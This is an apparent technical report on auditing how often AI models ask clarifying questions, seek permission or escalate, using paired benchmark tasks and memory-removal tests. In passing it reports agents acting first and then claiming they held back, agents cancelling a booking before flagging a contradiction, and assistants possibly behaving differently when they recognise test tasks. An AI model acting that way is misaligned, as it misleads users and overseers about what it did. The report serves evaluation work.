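| Everything else | 800 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Without weights, the share of unasked tasks that needed a question would seem to be 12 ÷ 80 = 15%. The weighted estimate is 60 ÷ 880, or about 7%. But weighting counts every miss among the ordinary tasks twenty times, so if reviewers had found three instead of two, the estimated total would have risen from 60 to 80. A developer should therefore not cut the reviews of ordinary tasks too far.

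The same method makes a mediocre monitor useful. Reviewers can examine every task the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest, to find errors it missed as well. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a similar design for finding mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. The researchers examined every report that a keyword search flagged and a large random sample of the others.

### Who can judge that a question was needed

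A reviewer should judge whether a question was needed from the request and the records available to the assistant, before seeing the result. An assistant that guesses between two contacts named Sarah will be right half the time, but it should have asked even when it guessed correctly. Reviewers should then record separately whether the result was what the user wanted. Otherwise they will miss errors caused by outdated preferences, such as the old delivery address in the first section.

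People can agree well on whether a request is ambiguous. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two authors independently labeled 80 requests and disagreed on only 4, all from a group of clear requests chosen to be difficult. But whether a question is worth asking also depends on the user's history and what is at stake.

An outsider will find the result harder to judge. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' conversations with AI, says in its annotation guidelines that correctness is extremely hard to evaluate without fully understanding what the user intended. Annotators instead judge how satisfied the user seemed, and can answer "Cannot Judge" after about three minutes. Reviewers of an assistant's tasks need that option too, because forced guesses would distort *m*.

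Reviewers can also judge by general impression, so one who likes the result may conclude that no question was needed. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* that outsiders' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable when averaged over several people. But many of the separate ratings mostly reflected a single overall opinion of the conversation. To prevent this, a developer can end the record just before the assistant asked or acted and have reviewers first decide whether it should ask. Reviewers then also don't know what the assistant did, much as the human reviewer for *Governance by Evidence* (2025) did not see the AI's labels.

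Users know best what they wanted, but their judgments vary. In a study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. A user's later verdict is therefore more reliable on the things they care about most.

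Reviewers also have to distinguish the assistant's questions about facts from its requests for permission. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-using agents with simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. A question about a stated requirement can still be needed as a request for approval. Some of these users had asked to review actions first, and the agents then asked mostly to confirm.

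A written procedure makes reviewers more consistent. *AgentHabit* (2026) instructs them to find the first missing fact that could change the result, then classify how the agent responded. The agent may have asked and waited, asked but kept working, stated an assumption, treated an assumption as fact, or left out that part of the task. A stated assumption makes the failure partly visible because the user has a chance to object.

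*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates replies that state an assumption from replies that show no sign of noticing the gap, and this distinction also gives a clue to why the assistant missed a question. If most replies that should have asked a question state an assumption instead, the assistant notices gaps but goes ahead anyway, like C. If most show no sign of noticing the gap, it may have stopped noticing gaps, like B, or it may have noticed them without saying so.

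Reviewers would save time if the assistant listed its own assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that lists an agent's assumptions and the requirements it found too little information about. But such lists can be incomplete. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turned engineering requests into design specifications and marked the values they had assumed. Inspecting a specification did not reliably reveal when an agent had invented an interpretation. Reviewers therefore still have to look for gaps in the request itself.

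Reviewers' mistakes matter most when few questions are needed. Suppose reviewers wrongly conclude that a question was needed in 3% of the tasks that needed none, and make no other errors. They would estimate A's hit rate at 64% instead of 80%, because most of the misses they reported would be their own mistakes. B's estimate would barely change, from 30% to 28%. Careless reviewing can therefore make an assistant that has learned a great deal look disengaged. If reviewers with more expertise recheck some of the tasks, the developer can estimate these error rates and apply the correction for imperfect medical tests from the first section.

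### Learning or easier tasks

Even a perfect review does not show whether fewer tasks need a question because the assistant has learned or because the tasks have become easier. For a hint, reviewers can note whether the details needed for each task that required no question were in the user's request or in the assistant's records. If more of them are in the records than before, learning is the likelier explanation. But the assistant may have guessed even when the right answer was in its records. A developer has to run the same tasks with and without the assistant's memory to find out whether it relies on what it has learned. Paired tasks that differ only in whether a question is needed can show whether it still notices when details are missing.

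## Test tasks with a known need to ask

Reviewers of everyday tasks have to work out afterwards whether the assistant should have asked a question. A developer can avoid this by writing test tasks and deciding in advance which ones need a question. The developer can also keep the share of those tasks fixed, so that a change in the mix cannot explain a drop in the asking rate.

### Making sure that a question is needed

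The simplest way to make a task that requires a question is to remove a detail from a complete one. But the assistant has no need to ask if it can find the detail elsewhere or guess it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, most with three to five missing details. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". To make guessing harder, the researchers rejected gaps that a professional could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failure. They also checked that each task could be solved, but almost only by an agent that asks. Models that could not ask had to fail at least 95% of the time, and at least one model had to succeed nearly 90% of the time when given all the details.

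The assistant also needs some sign that a detail is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on complete and incomplete versions of 48 tasks. When the instructions omitted a task's restrictions or left them vague, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. Not every violation involves a missed question, because an agent has no reason to ask about a rule unless something suggests that the rule exists. A planted task about permission should therefore include a hint, such as a folder marked "confidential".

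### Why each task needs a twin

If every test task needs a question, an assistant that always asks gets a perfect score. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to clarify requests, compares several such methods on vague and complete instructions. Some of the agents asked about a similar share of the vague instructions but differed substantially in how often they made the right decision overall, because that figure also drops when they ask unneeded questions about complete instructions.

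Pairing a task the agent should carry out with one where it should stop tests for both needless stops and failures to stop. *AgentAbstain*, from July 2026, has 263 such pairs, and the two tasks in each differ by one change to the request, the data or the tools. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always stops scores 0%. An agent that stops at random with probability *q* on each task gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

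Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy of the 17 models, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. On average, models carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have and stopped in 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. If success on the two sides of a pair were unrelated, these averages would give a paired accuracy of about 48%, which is close to the actual 45.7%, so being able to do a task hardly helped an agent notice when it shouldn't do it.

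The scores also depended on the reason to stop. Average paired accuracy was 51% when a detail was missing, 36% when an action was risky enough to need confirmation, and 67% when the agent lacked a required tool. These cases correspond roughly to a missing fact, a missing permission and a task beyond the assistant's competence. A single score could therefore hide a serious weakness with permissions. Refusals also count as stopping, so the scores do not measure how often models asked a question.

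### Judging an action and carrying it out

Each scenario in Pochampally's DelegationBench (October 2026) gives a model a request, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. Three computer science students labeled the scenarios independently.

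Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. An assistant following it would ask for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, ask for permission if it contains one of 14 risky words, and otherwise act. The rule matched the students' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), whereas the models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the labels most often (73.4%), yet raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

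Pairs can also mislead if they differ in more than one way. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Across all 12 stakes pairs, higher stakes made GPT-5.6 Sol act 41.7 percentage points less often. Excluding the pairs with unintended changes reduced the difference to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Few pairs remained, so these figures are rough, but a developer should have someone check each pair for unintended differences.

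In a follow-up, the models received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten asked less often than when they had judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. When judging, a model saw the proposed action and a menu that included asking, whereas when acting, it had to work out the action itself and the task didn't mention permission, though it could still ask. An everyday assistant also has to work out its own actions, so a developer should test it with working tools and not rely on what it says it would do.

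### Gaps that appear only during the work

In longer tasks, an assistant may not discover what it lacks until it has started. Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks to account for this. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the written request alone. A test that shows the assistant a request and waits for its questions would therefore miss many that it would ask later.

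In this benchmark, a separate language model plays the human. It supplies the missing detail if a question targets a real gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The researchers measure recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that target a real gap. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

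Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions to cover four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table gives the results from April 2026. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks solved, all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks solved, all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1 |
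|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The large drops in tasks solved overstate how often the models failed to ask, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. The average task has 3.8 gaps, so an agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each one would ask about all of them in only about 43% of attempts (0.8^3.8).

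Newer models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved within three attempts. They are not fully comparable with the April results, since Claude Opus 4.6 had 24% in April for both kinds of task combined and now has 38.3%. But on the current leaderboard, the best models solve about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

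The tasks are almost impossible to solve without the missing details, so the leading models must now be asking about all the gaps in most tasks, in at least one of three attempts. An everyday assistant usually gets one attempt. If attempts at the same task are independent, a score of 80% over three attempts could mean a single-attempt score anywhere from about 42% to 80%. The share of tasks solved also doesn't measure how many unneeded questions a model asked.

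The table below shows the paired accuracy and Ask-F1 scores that the assistants from the first section, whose asking rates all fell from 31% to about 12%, would get. These scores hold if the assistants' hit and false-alarm rates on test tasks match those in everyday use, and if success on one side of a pair doesn't affect the chance of success on the other.

| | Paired accuracy | Ask-F1 in everyday tasks | Ask-F1 in paired tasks |
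|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72% | 79% | 84% |
| Assistant A (learned preferences) | 77% | 74% | 87% |
| Assistant B (lost sensitivity) | 29% | 43% | 45% |
| Assistant C (raised its threshold) | 37% | 53% | 54% |

In everyday tasks, A's Ask-F1 falls even though the assistant has improved. It has fewer needed questions left to ask, so unneeded ones make up a larger share of those it asks. Half of the paired tasks always need a question, and A's score rises on them. Both scores show that something is wrong with B and C, but a developer needs the separate hit and false-alarm rates to find out what.

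Trinh and colleagues also tried to train better judgment in Qwen3 32B. They gave the model a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A further reward at the end depended on the share of gaps the model had asked about. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short post on the results, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks.

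Both precision and recall improved. Lowering the threshold for asking would normally reduce precision, so the model probably also became better at recognizing gaps. A model trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, though by less. CIGAsk, the method from an earlier section that trained a model on financial tables, carried over poorly to other subjects. Training may have carried over better here because database and programming tasks both involve exploring files and tools before a gap becomes visible. Each test used only 30 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

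### Asking when the assistant should hand over

Even when an assistant is right to stop, asking a question can be the wrong way to do it. Zheng, Yao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, using 400 fictional episodes, such as prescription requests and calls to a nurse, drawn from 40 scenarios. Each scenario has a complete version and four altered ones, which involve a missing fact, an outdated summary, a conflict between sources, or a warning sign that arrives after the request. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a clinician.

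The best of five small open models made the right decision in 97% of the complete episodes. But across all versions, the five models missed 32% to 97% of the escalations the benchmark required, even though their instructions said a missed escalation did more harm than an unnecessary one. The table shows what three of them did when they should have escalated.

| Model | Stopped in some way | Asked for clarification | Escalated |
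|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 70% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 29% | 68% |

A test that counted every stop as correct would have given all three models hit rates above 90%. In one episode, a patient asked for a refill of thyroid medicine, then reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma-3-4B named these symptoms in its explanation but asked for clarification instead of alerting a clinician. With a basic prompt that only defined the four options, Gemma escalated in 64% of the cases that required it. The fuller prompt added a checklist of problems to look for, the warning about missed escalations and a request for honest confidence ratings. With that prompt, Gemma escalated in only 52% of those cases and asked for clarification more often.

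One author wrote all the labels and no clinician checked them, so these rates measure agreement with that author's policy, not clinical safety. The largest model had 9.7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models. Auditors of any assistant can still use the distinction by specifying for each task whether the assistant should ask for a fact, request permission or hand over the decision.

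### When a late question counts as a miss

An assistant can also ask the right question too late. One *AgentAbstain* task tells the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. In 2.6% of all runs where an agent should have stopped, it acted first and then claimed to have held back. On tasks that involved changing something, the share was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

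In May 2026, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer changes as work goes on. The researchers prevented agents from asking questions and supplied a missing detail at a set point in the task. They calculated these points from the number of steps the agent usually took when it had all the details from the beginning. The table shows the share of tasks solved within three attempts, for short tasks that use various online tools and for code repairs. A missing goal means the agent did not know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it did not know which data to use.

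| When the detail arrived | Short tasks, missing goal | Short tasks, missing input | Code repair, missing goal | Code repair, missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

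On the short tasks, clarifying the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. The study concludes that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The code repairs support this better than the short tasks, where an answer about inputs at 30% raised success only from 33% to 36%. The study also concludes that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but in code repair even the latest answers helped. Each figure is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

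Models that could choose when to ask tended to ask late. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

In each test task, a developer can mark the first action that depends on the missing detail and count a question as a hit only if it comes before that action. This is more precise than a fixed limit such as "within the first ten steps", because the latest useful moment to ask depends on the task. If the assistant asks in 80% of the tasks that need a question, but a quarter of those questions come too late, its hit rate is 60%. The rule is stricter when permission is missing, because permission has to come before the action.

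### A repeated audit

A developer can check whether an assistant is becoming disengaged by repeating the paired tasks, for example every three months. The questions should concern matters the user has never settled, because learning the user's preferences gives the assistant no reason to ask less about them.

Suppose the assistant's records don't show how long the user will be away. One task could be to book the dog into a kennel from Friday, and the matching task to book the dog in from Friday to Monday. The assistant should ask for the return date in the first task and make the booking in the second. Before each audit, someone has to search the records to confirm they don't contain the answer.

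The assistant should work in a copy of its normal environment, with its usual instructions, memory and tools, but with simulated accounts so that it cannot book a real kennel. The developer should delete the copy afterwards so that the assistant does not mistake test answers for the user's preferences.

How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the software that assembles the information the model sees and runs its tools. Huang and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses and found that how often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. If a company has changed both the model and the harness since the last audit, it should also test the new model in the old harness. Otherwise it may mistake an effect of the harness for an effect of the model.

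How many tasks an audit needs depends on how small a change it should detect. If the hit rate falls from H₁ to H₂, the number of tasks that need a question in each period is about

7.85 × [H₁(1 − H₁) + H₂(1 − H₂)] ÷ (H₁ − H₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (its statistical power) and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 tasks.

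| Hit rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needing a question in each period |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36 |
| 60% | 79 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |

With 80 pairs, assistant A should ask about 64 of the 80 needed questions, as it would have at the start. B should ask about 24 and C about 30. The audit would easily separate learning from disengagement, but not B from C. B and C differ more clearly in how often they ask unneeded questions (4% of the time for B and 0.7% for C), but detecting that difference reliably would take about 330 tasks that need no question. To detect a fall to 60% separately for facts, permissions and handovers, the developer needs about 80 pairs of each kind.

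Near-copies of the same task add less information than independent ones. Zheng and colleagues calculated their margins of error from 32 scenarios, not from the 320 test episodes based on them. If each scenario has *m* versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tasks is

number of tasks ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Eighty tasks made from 20 scenarios in four versions each provide only as much information as 32 independent tasks if the correlation between versions of the same scenario is 0.5. An audit of that size would reliably detect a drop in the hit rate from 80% only if it fell to about 48% or lower.

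New tasks may also be harder than the previous ones. A developer who has kept the earlier version of the assistant can rule this out by giving both versions the same new tasks. This can also reduce the number of tasks needed. If only the earlier version asks the needed question on 25% of tasks, and only the new version does on 5%, about 57 tasks are enough to detect the fall from 80% to 60%.

### Recognizable tests

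If an assistant can recognize test tasks, it may ask more questions in them than in everyday work. Training on similar tasks could teach it that certain phrases call for a question, even if it doesn't know it is being tested. Zheng and colleagues built simple detectors that searched for words signalling risk, conflict or missing information. The detectors caught all 30 phrases they had been written for but none of 30 paraphrases. For example, the risk detector recognized "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea".

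Writing new tasks for each audit makes memorization harder. *AgentAbstain* includes a program that generates new pairs, and three people rated 94, 96 and 98 of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of their 300 tasks private and ban obvious placeholders such as "TODO". But tasks produced from the same template can share telltale phrases, so a developer should vary who or what writes them.

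Changing a task's wording can itself change how often a model acts. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, how often the model acted varied by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by more than 52 for GPT-OSS-20B. An audit should therefore use several formats and keep the same mix in each period.

A test can also remind the assistant to ask. Scale Labs reports that it uses its benchmark's system prompt to tell the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and to consult them about anything it cannot find out for itself. An assistant without such a reminder may ask less. A developer can check for this by comparing the hit rate in the audit with an estimate from a random review of everyday tasks. If the assistant asks 80% of the needed questions in tests but only 40% in everyday use, the test tasks are recognizable or their gaps are too obvious.

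### When people disagree about the right answer

People can disagree about which tasks need a question, even when a test's designers have decided in advance. The three students who labeled DelegationBench were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios and had no majority on seven. Their agreement on whether the model should act at all was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators in *AgentAbstain* agreed far more, but they were judging whether a finished pair was well designed, which is easier than choosing a response without seeing the intended one.

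Wrong labels make an audit less sensitive. Suppose a fifth of the tasks labeled as needing a question don't need one, and the assistant asks in 10% of those. If its true hit rate fell from 80% to 60%, the measured rate would fall from 66% to 50%, and the audit would need about 145 tasks instead of 80 to detect the change.

Keeping only the tasks that everyone agrees on would solve this problem, but those tasks probably contain the most obvious gaps. An assistant like C, which has raised its threshold for asking, still asks when the need is obvious, so it could have a high hit rate on the unanimous tasks while missing most of the subtler gaps. A developer should keep the disputed tasks and report their results separately.

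Some disputes are about what the user has authorized, and a written rule can settle those. In one DelegationBench pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting, and the user has either asked for that or only asked the assistant to review the calendar for conflicts. Across the 12 such pairs, the models almost always stopped acting when the user had not requested the action, but a majority of the students still favored acting in 8 of them. Neither answer is right for every user. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules about when to ask, they made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time. If a user states whether the assistant may move meetings on its own, the developer can add that rule to the assistant's instructions and use the next audit to test whether the assistant still follows it.

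## Tests that remove or change what the assistant has learned

Paired tasks show whether an assistant still asks when a detail is missing, but not why it has stopped asking in everyday tasks. If it books a flight without checking which seat the user wants, it may know that this user likes the aisle, or it may book the aisle for everyone. The causal question is whether the assistant would have asked if it had learned nothing about this user. A developer can find out by changing what the assistant has learned and watching what it does.

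### Five changes to a copy of the assistant

As in the audit from the previous section, the developer uses copies of the assistant with simulated accounts, and gives them all the same tasks. One copy stays as it is for comparison. Each of the others gets one change:

- Remove the memory. An assistant that relied on it should ask about seats again.
- Put in another user's memory. An assistant that relies on its memory should now book the seat that the other user likes.
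- State the correct preference in the instructions. Any errors that disappear came from a lack of knowledge.
- Change the preference, for example by adding a conversation in which the user complains about sitting in the aisle. The assistant should ask again or switch to the window.
- Move the task to a context that the preference doesn't cover, such as a flight with a small child. The assistant should ask.

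The new context can differ very little from the old one. *MemHarness* (2026) used a language model to make minimal edits to household and shopping tasks so that a stored memory no longer applied. In one example, the memory recommended clicking "Buy Now" once the right options were selected, and the edit raised the price above the user's $50 limit.

The table shows what to expect if only one explanation is true. It covers recent tasks in which the assistant asked no questions. The predictions for an assistant that has lost sensitivity or raised its asking threshold assume that its memory contains nothing about seats.

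| Why the assistant asks nothing | Memory removed | Another user's memory | Correct preference stated | Preference changed | New context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the preference | Asks again | Books the other user's seat | No change | Asks or switches | Asks |
| Lost sensitivity | Still guesses | Books the other user's seat or still guesses | Fewer errors | Overlooks the complaint | Guesses |
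| Raised its asking threshold | Still guesses | Books the other user's seat or still guesses | Fewer errors | Seldom asks | Seldom asks |
| Easier tasks (the request names the seat) | No change | No change | No change | Books the seat in the request | Asks if a detail is missing |
| Stale preference | Asks again | Books the other user's seat | Fewer errors | Depends on why it is stale | May apply the old preference |

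Stating the correct preference shows whether the remembered one is stale, because it improves the results only if the memory was wrong. Removing the memory doesn't show this, because the assistant relied on its memory in both cases. The planted complaint then helps explain why the preference went stale. If the assistant responds to the complaint, it had probably never received evidence of the earlier change, and if it ignores it, it has trouble updating. Distinguishing lost sensitivity from a raised threshold takes paired tasks, because none of the five changes does so reliably.

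### How much of the fall comes from memory

Assistants A, B and C from the first section all went from asking questions in 31% of tasks to about 12%. When the developer removes A's memory, A has to ask its old questions again, so its rate returns to 31%. B and C stay at about 12% because they had learned nothing that the developer could remove. An assistant whose tasks have become easier also stays at about 12%.

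The first section also described an assistant that had learned something but was partly disengaged. Its memory had lowered the share of tasks needing a question from 30% to 20%, but it asked only half of the needed questions. Without the memory, it would ask in

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 17% of tasks.

The memory therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 19-point fall, and the other 14 points have another cause. This split is approximate because memory prevents fewer questions when the assistant already asks fewer. If the developer gave the same memory to the original version of the assistant, its asking rate would fall by 7 points, from 31% to 24%.

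By the formula in the previous section, the developer needs about 70 tasks with the memory and 70 without it to detect A's rise from 12% to 31%. Detecting a rise from 12% to 17% takes more than 700 of each, though usually fewer if both conditions use the same tasks.

A model can also give different answers to the same request by chance. *ConMem* (2026), a method for testing single memories, therefore separates the quality of an answer from the effect of the memory on it. A model answers the same request with and without the memory. An auditor who can see the user's earlier conversations then judges whether the memory caused any difference between the two answers, and if so, whether its effect was useful, unnecessary or risky.

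### Choosing another user's memory

Another user's memory may differ from the original user's in many ways besides the preference being tested. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, studied this problem with a language model that sorted news articles into 15 categories. For each user, the model also received six items from that user's history. The researchers then replaced or hid this history without retraining the model.

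| History the model received | Correct categories |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' items, matched by category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Using a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while using the matched items from other users lowered it by only 0.9 points. Most of the larger loss therefore came from the change of topic rather than from losing information about the user.

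The same mistake is easy to make with an assistant. If the developer gives a frequent flyer's assistant the memory of someone who never flies, the assistant will start asking about seats again because the new memory doesn't mention them. It would be better to use the memory of someone who also flies often but prefers window seats. An assistant that uses its memory should then book a window seat without asking.

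Hiding the history can exaggerate its value too. The model did 4.8 points better with the user's history than with it hidden, but only 2.3 points better than a separate model trained to work without one. For an assistant trained to use memories, the fairer comparison is with a version trained without them.

Removing one record may not remove what the assistant has learned. When Romanova and colleagues replaced one or two of the six items, accuracy changed by at most about half a point. If a developer deletes the note that a user prefers aisle seats, the assistant may still infer the preference from old bookings, so the developer has to remove every record that implies it.

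The swap itself could also disturb the assistant. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, checked for this in simulated robots that had to return a block to the tray it came from. Both trays were empty when the robot had to choose, so only its memory could show which was right. When the researchers replaced the memory with a reconstruction of the same history, one robot system succeeded in all 48 runs and the other in 47. When the substituted history pointed to the wrong tray, both systems headed for that tray and failed in every run. For an assistant, the equivalent check is to export its memory, load it back unchanged, and confirm that the assistant behaves as before.

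### MemPABench: four months with four simulated users

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used four of the five changes in MemPABench, a benchmark published in October 2026. Its four simulated users are based on characters from two television comedies but have new names. Over four simulated months, each user has 99 sessions with an assistant that handles email, calendars, shopping and travel.

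The assistant has to learn how each user wants it to work. The benchmark covers 14 preferences, including how long replies should be, whether the assistant may send messages without approval, and whether it should ask about missing details or fill them in. Each preference has two or three possible settings. A user's setting can differ between work and private life, so the assistant has 28 settings to learn for each user.

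In 94 of the sessions, users reveal their preferences only through their reactions. For example, when an assistant texted someone without checking, one user replied that she had to see anything going to another person first. In the other five sessions, something goes wrong and the user states a new rule. One assistant handled three errands in a single reply and left a cheap flight unbooked, so the user told it to work on one item at a time.

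Li and colleagues used short, isolated sessions called probes to test what the assistants had learned. Each probe started from a saved copy of the assistant's memory and the simulated world, without the earlier conversations, and required one decision. The researchers discarded the copy afterwards, so no probe could affect another. They tested all 28 preferences at the end, and also tested the five changing ones just before they changed. They ran every probe three times. The assistant had to name the setting it had chosen, so the researchers could compare it exactly with the correct one.

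The study covered four models and four memory systems. One system, file memory, condenses older conversations into a text file that the assistant reads in full. The other three store messages or extracted facts and retrieve those most similar to the user's latest message. For comparison, the assistant also worked with no memory, and with the correct setting stated in its prompt.

The table gives averages over the four models. The third column counts a preference only if the assistant chose correctly both before and after the change, and the fourth only if it chose correctly both at work and in private life.

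| Condition | Correct choices | Right before and after a change | Right in both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| Correct setting stated | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

An assistant with no memory did only slightly better than random choice, which would be correct 45.2% of the time. File memory added 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6), and the three retrieval systems added almost nothing.

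File memory also helped assistants follow changes, but 25.4% is still poor. Random guessing would be right both before and after the change in 25% of cases with two settings and 11% with three. An assistant that always makes the same choice scores zero, because the right setting before the change is wrong after it. This helps explain why the score without memory was so low.

File memory did not help assistants keep work and private life apart. They scored lower with it than with no memory, though the difference could be due to chance. A clearer problem was that they applied one context's preference to both in 26.9% of the cases where the contexts called for different behavior, compared with 6.0% without memory. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a private session. The memory file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where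 she wanted everything organized in a single reply.

In the same way, an assistant that is allowed to send work messages without approval could also stop asking before it writes to the user's family. The developer would correctly find that a memory had caused the drop in questions, but the assistant would have learned the wrong thing from it.

### Stored preferences that never reach the assistant

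The retrieval systems failed mostly because they did not show the assistant what it needed. Li and colleagues examined what the assistants could see just before they chose. An applicable preference appeared in only 7 of 334 probes with the retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory. In one case, the user had objected to a reminder she had not asked for. All the systems had stored the objection, but the retrieval systems returned other material, such as the reminder itself, and the assistant chose to send more reminders.

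If an assistant behaves the same in the removal test, without its memory, it may be ignoring the memory, or the memory may never have supplied anything relevant. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found large losses in accuracy when memory systems failed to supply relevant information. On a benchmark of personal preferences, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 28.5% of questions correctly with no history and 69.7% when it received exactly the relevant passages. With eleven memory systems, it scored between 38% and 46%. Some systems lost information when they condensed the conversations, and others kept it but made it harder to find.

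A developer should therefore log what the memory system shows the assistant in each task. It also helps to ask the assistant which seat the user prefers and, in a separate test, have it book a flight. An assistant that gives the right answer but books the wrong seat has a different problem from one that has no answer. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks did not test both knowledge and behavior for the same preference.

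### Defaults that look like learning

Most of the wrong choices in MemPABench's tests of changes and contexts matched what the same model did without memory. This default behavior can also be right by luck. The table shows each model's most common choice without memory for two preferences that affect how often it consults the user.

| Model | When details are missing | When an action may need approval |
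|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Asks for all of them at once (50%) | Acts and reports afterwards (51%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fills them in (50%) | Acts and reports afterwards (67%) |
| HY4-Preview | Fills them in (57%) | Asks only before important changes or contact with others (50%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Fills them in (52%) | Asks only before important changes or contact with others (100%) |

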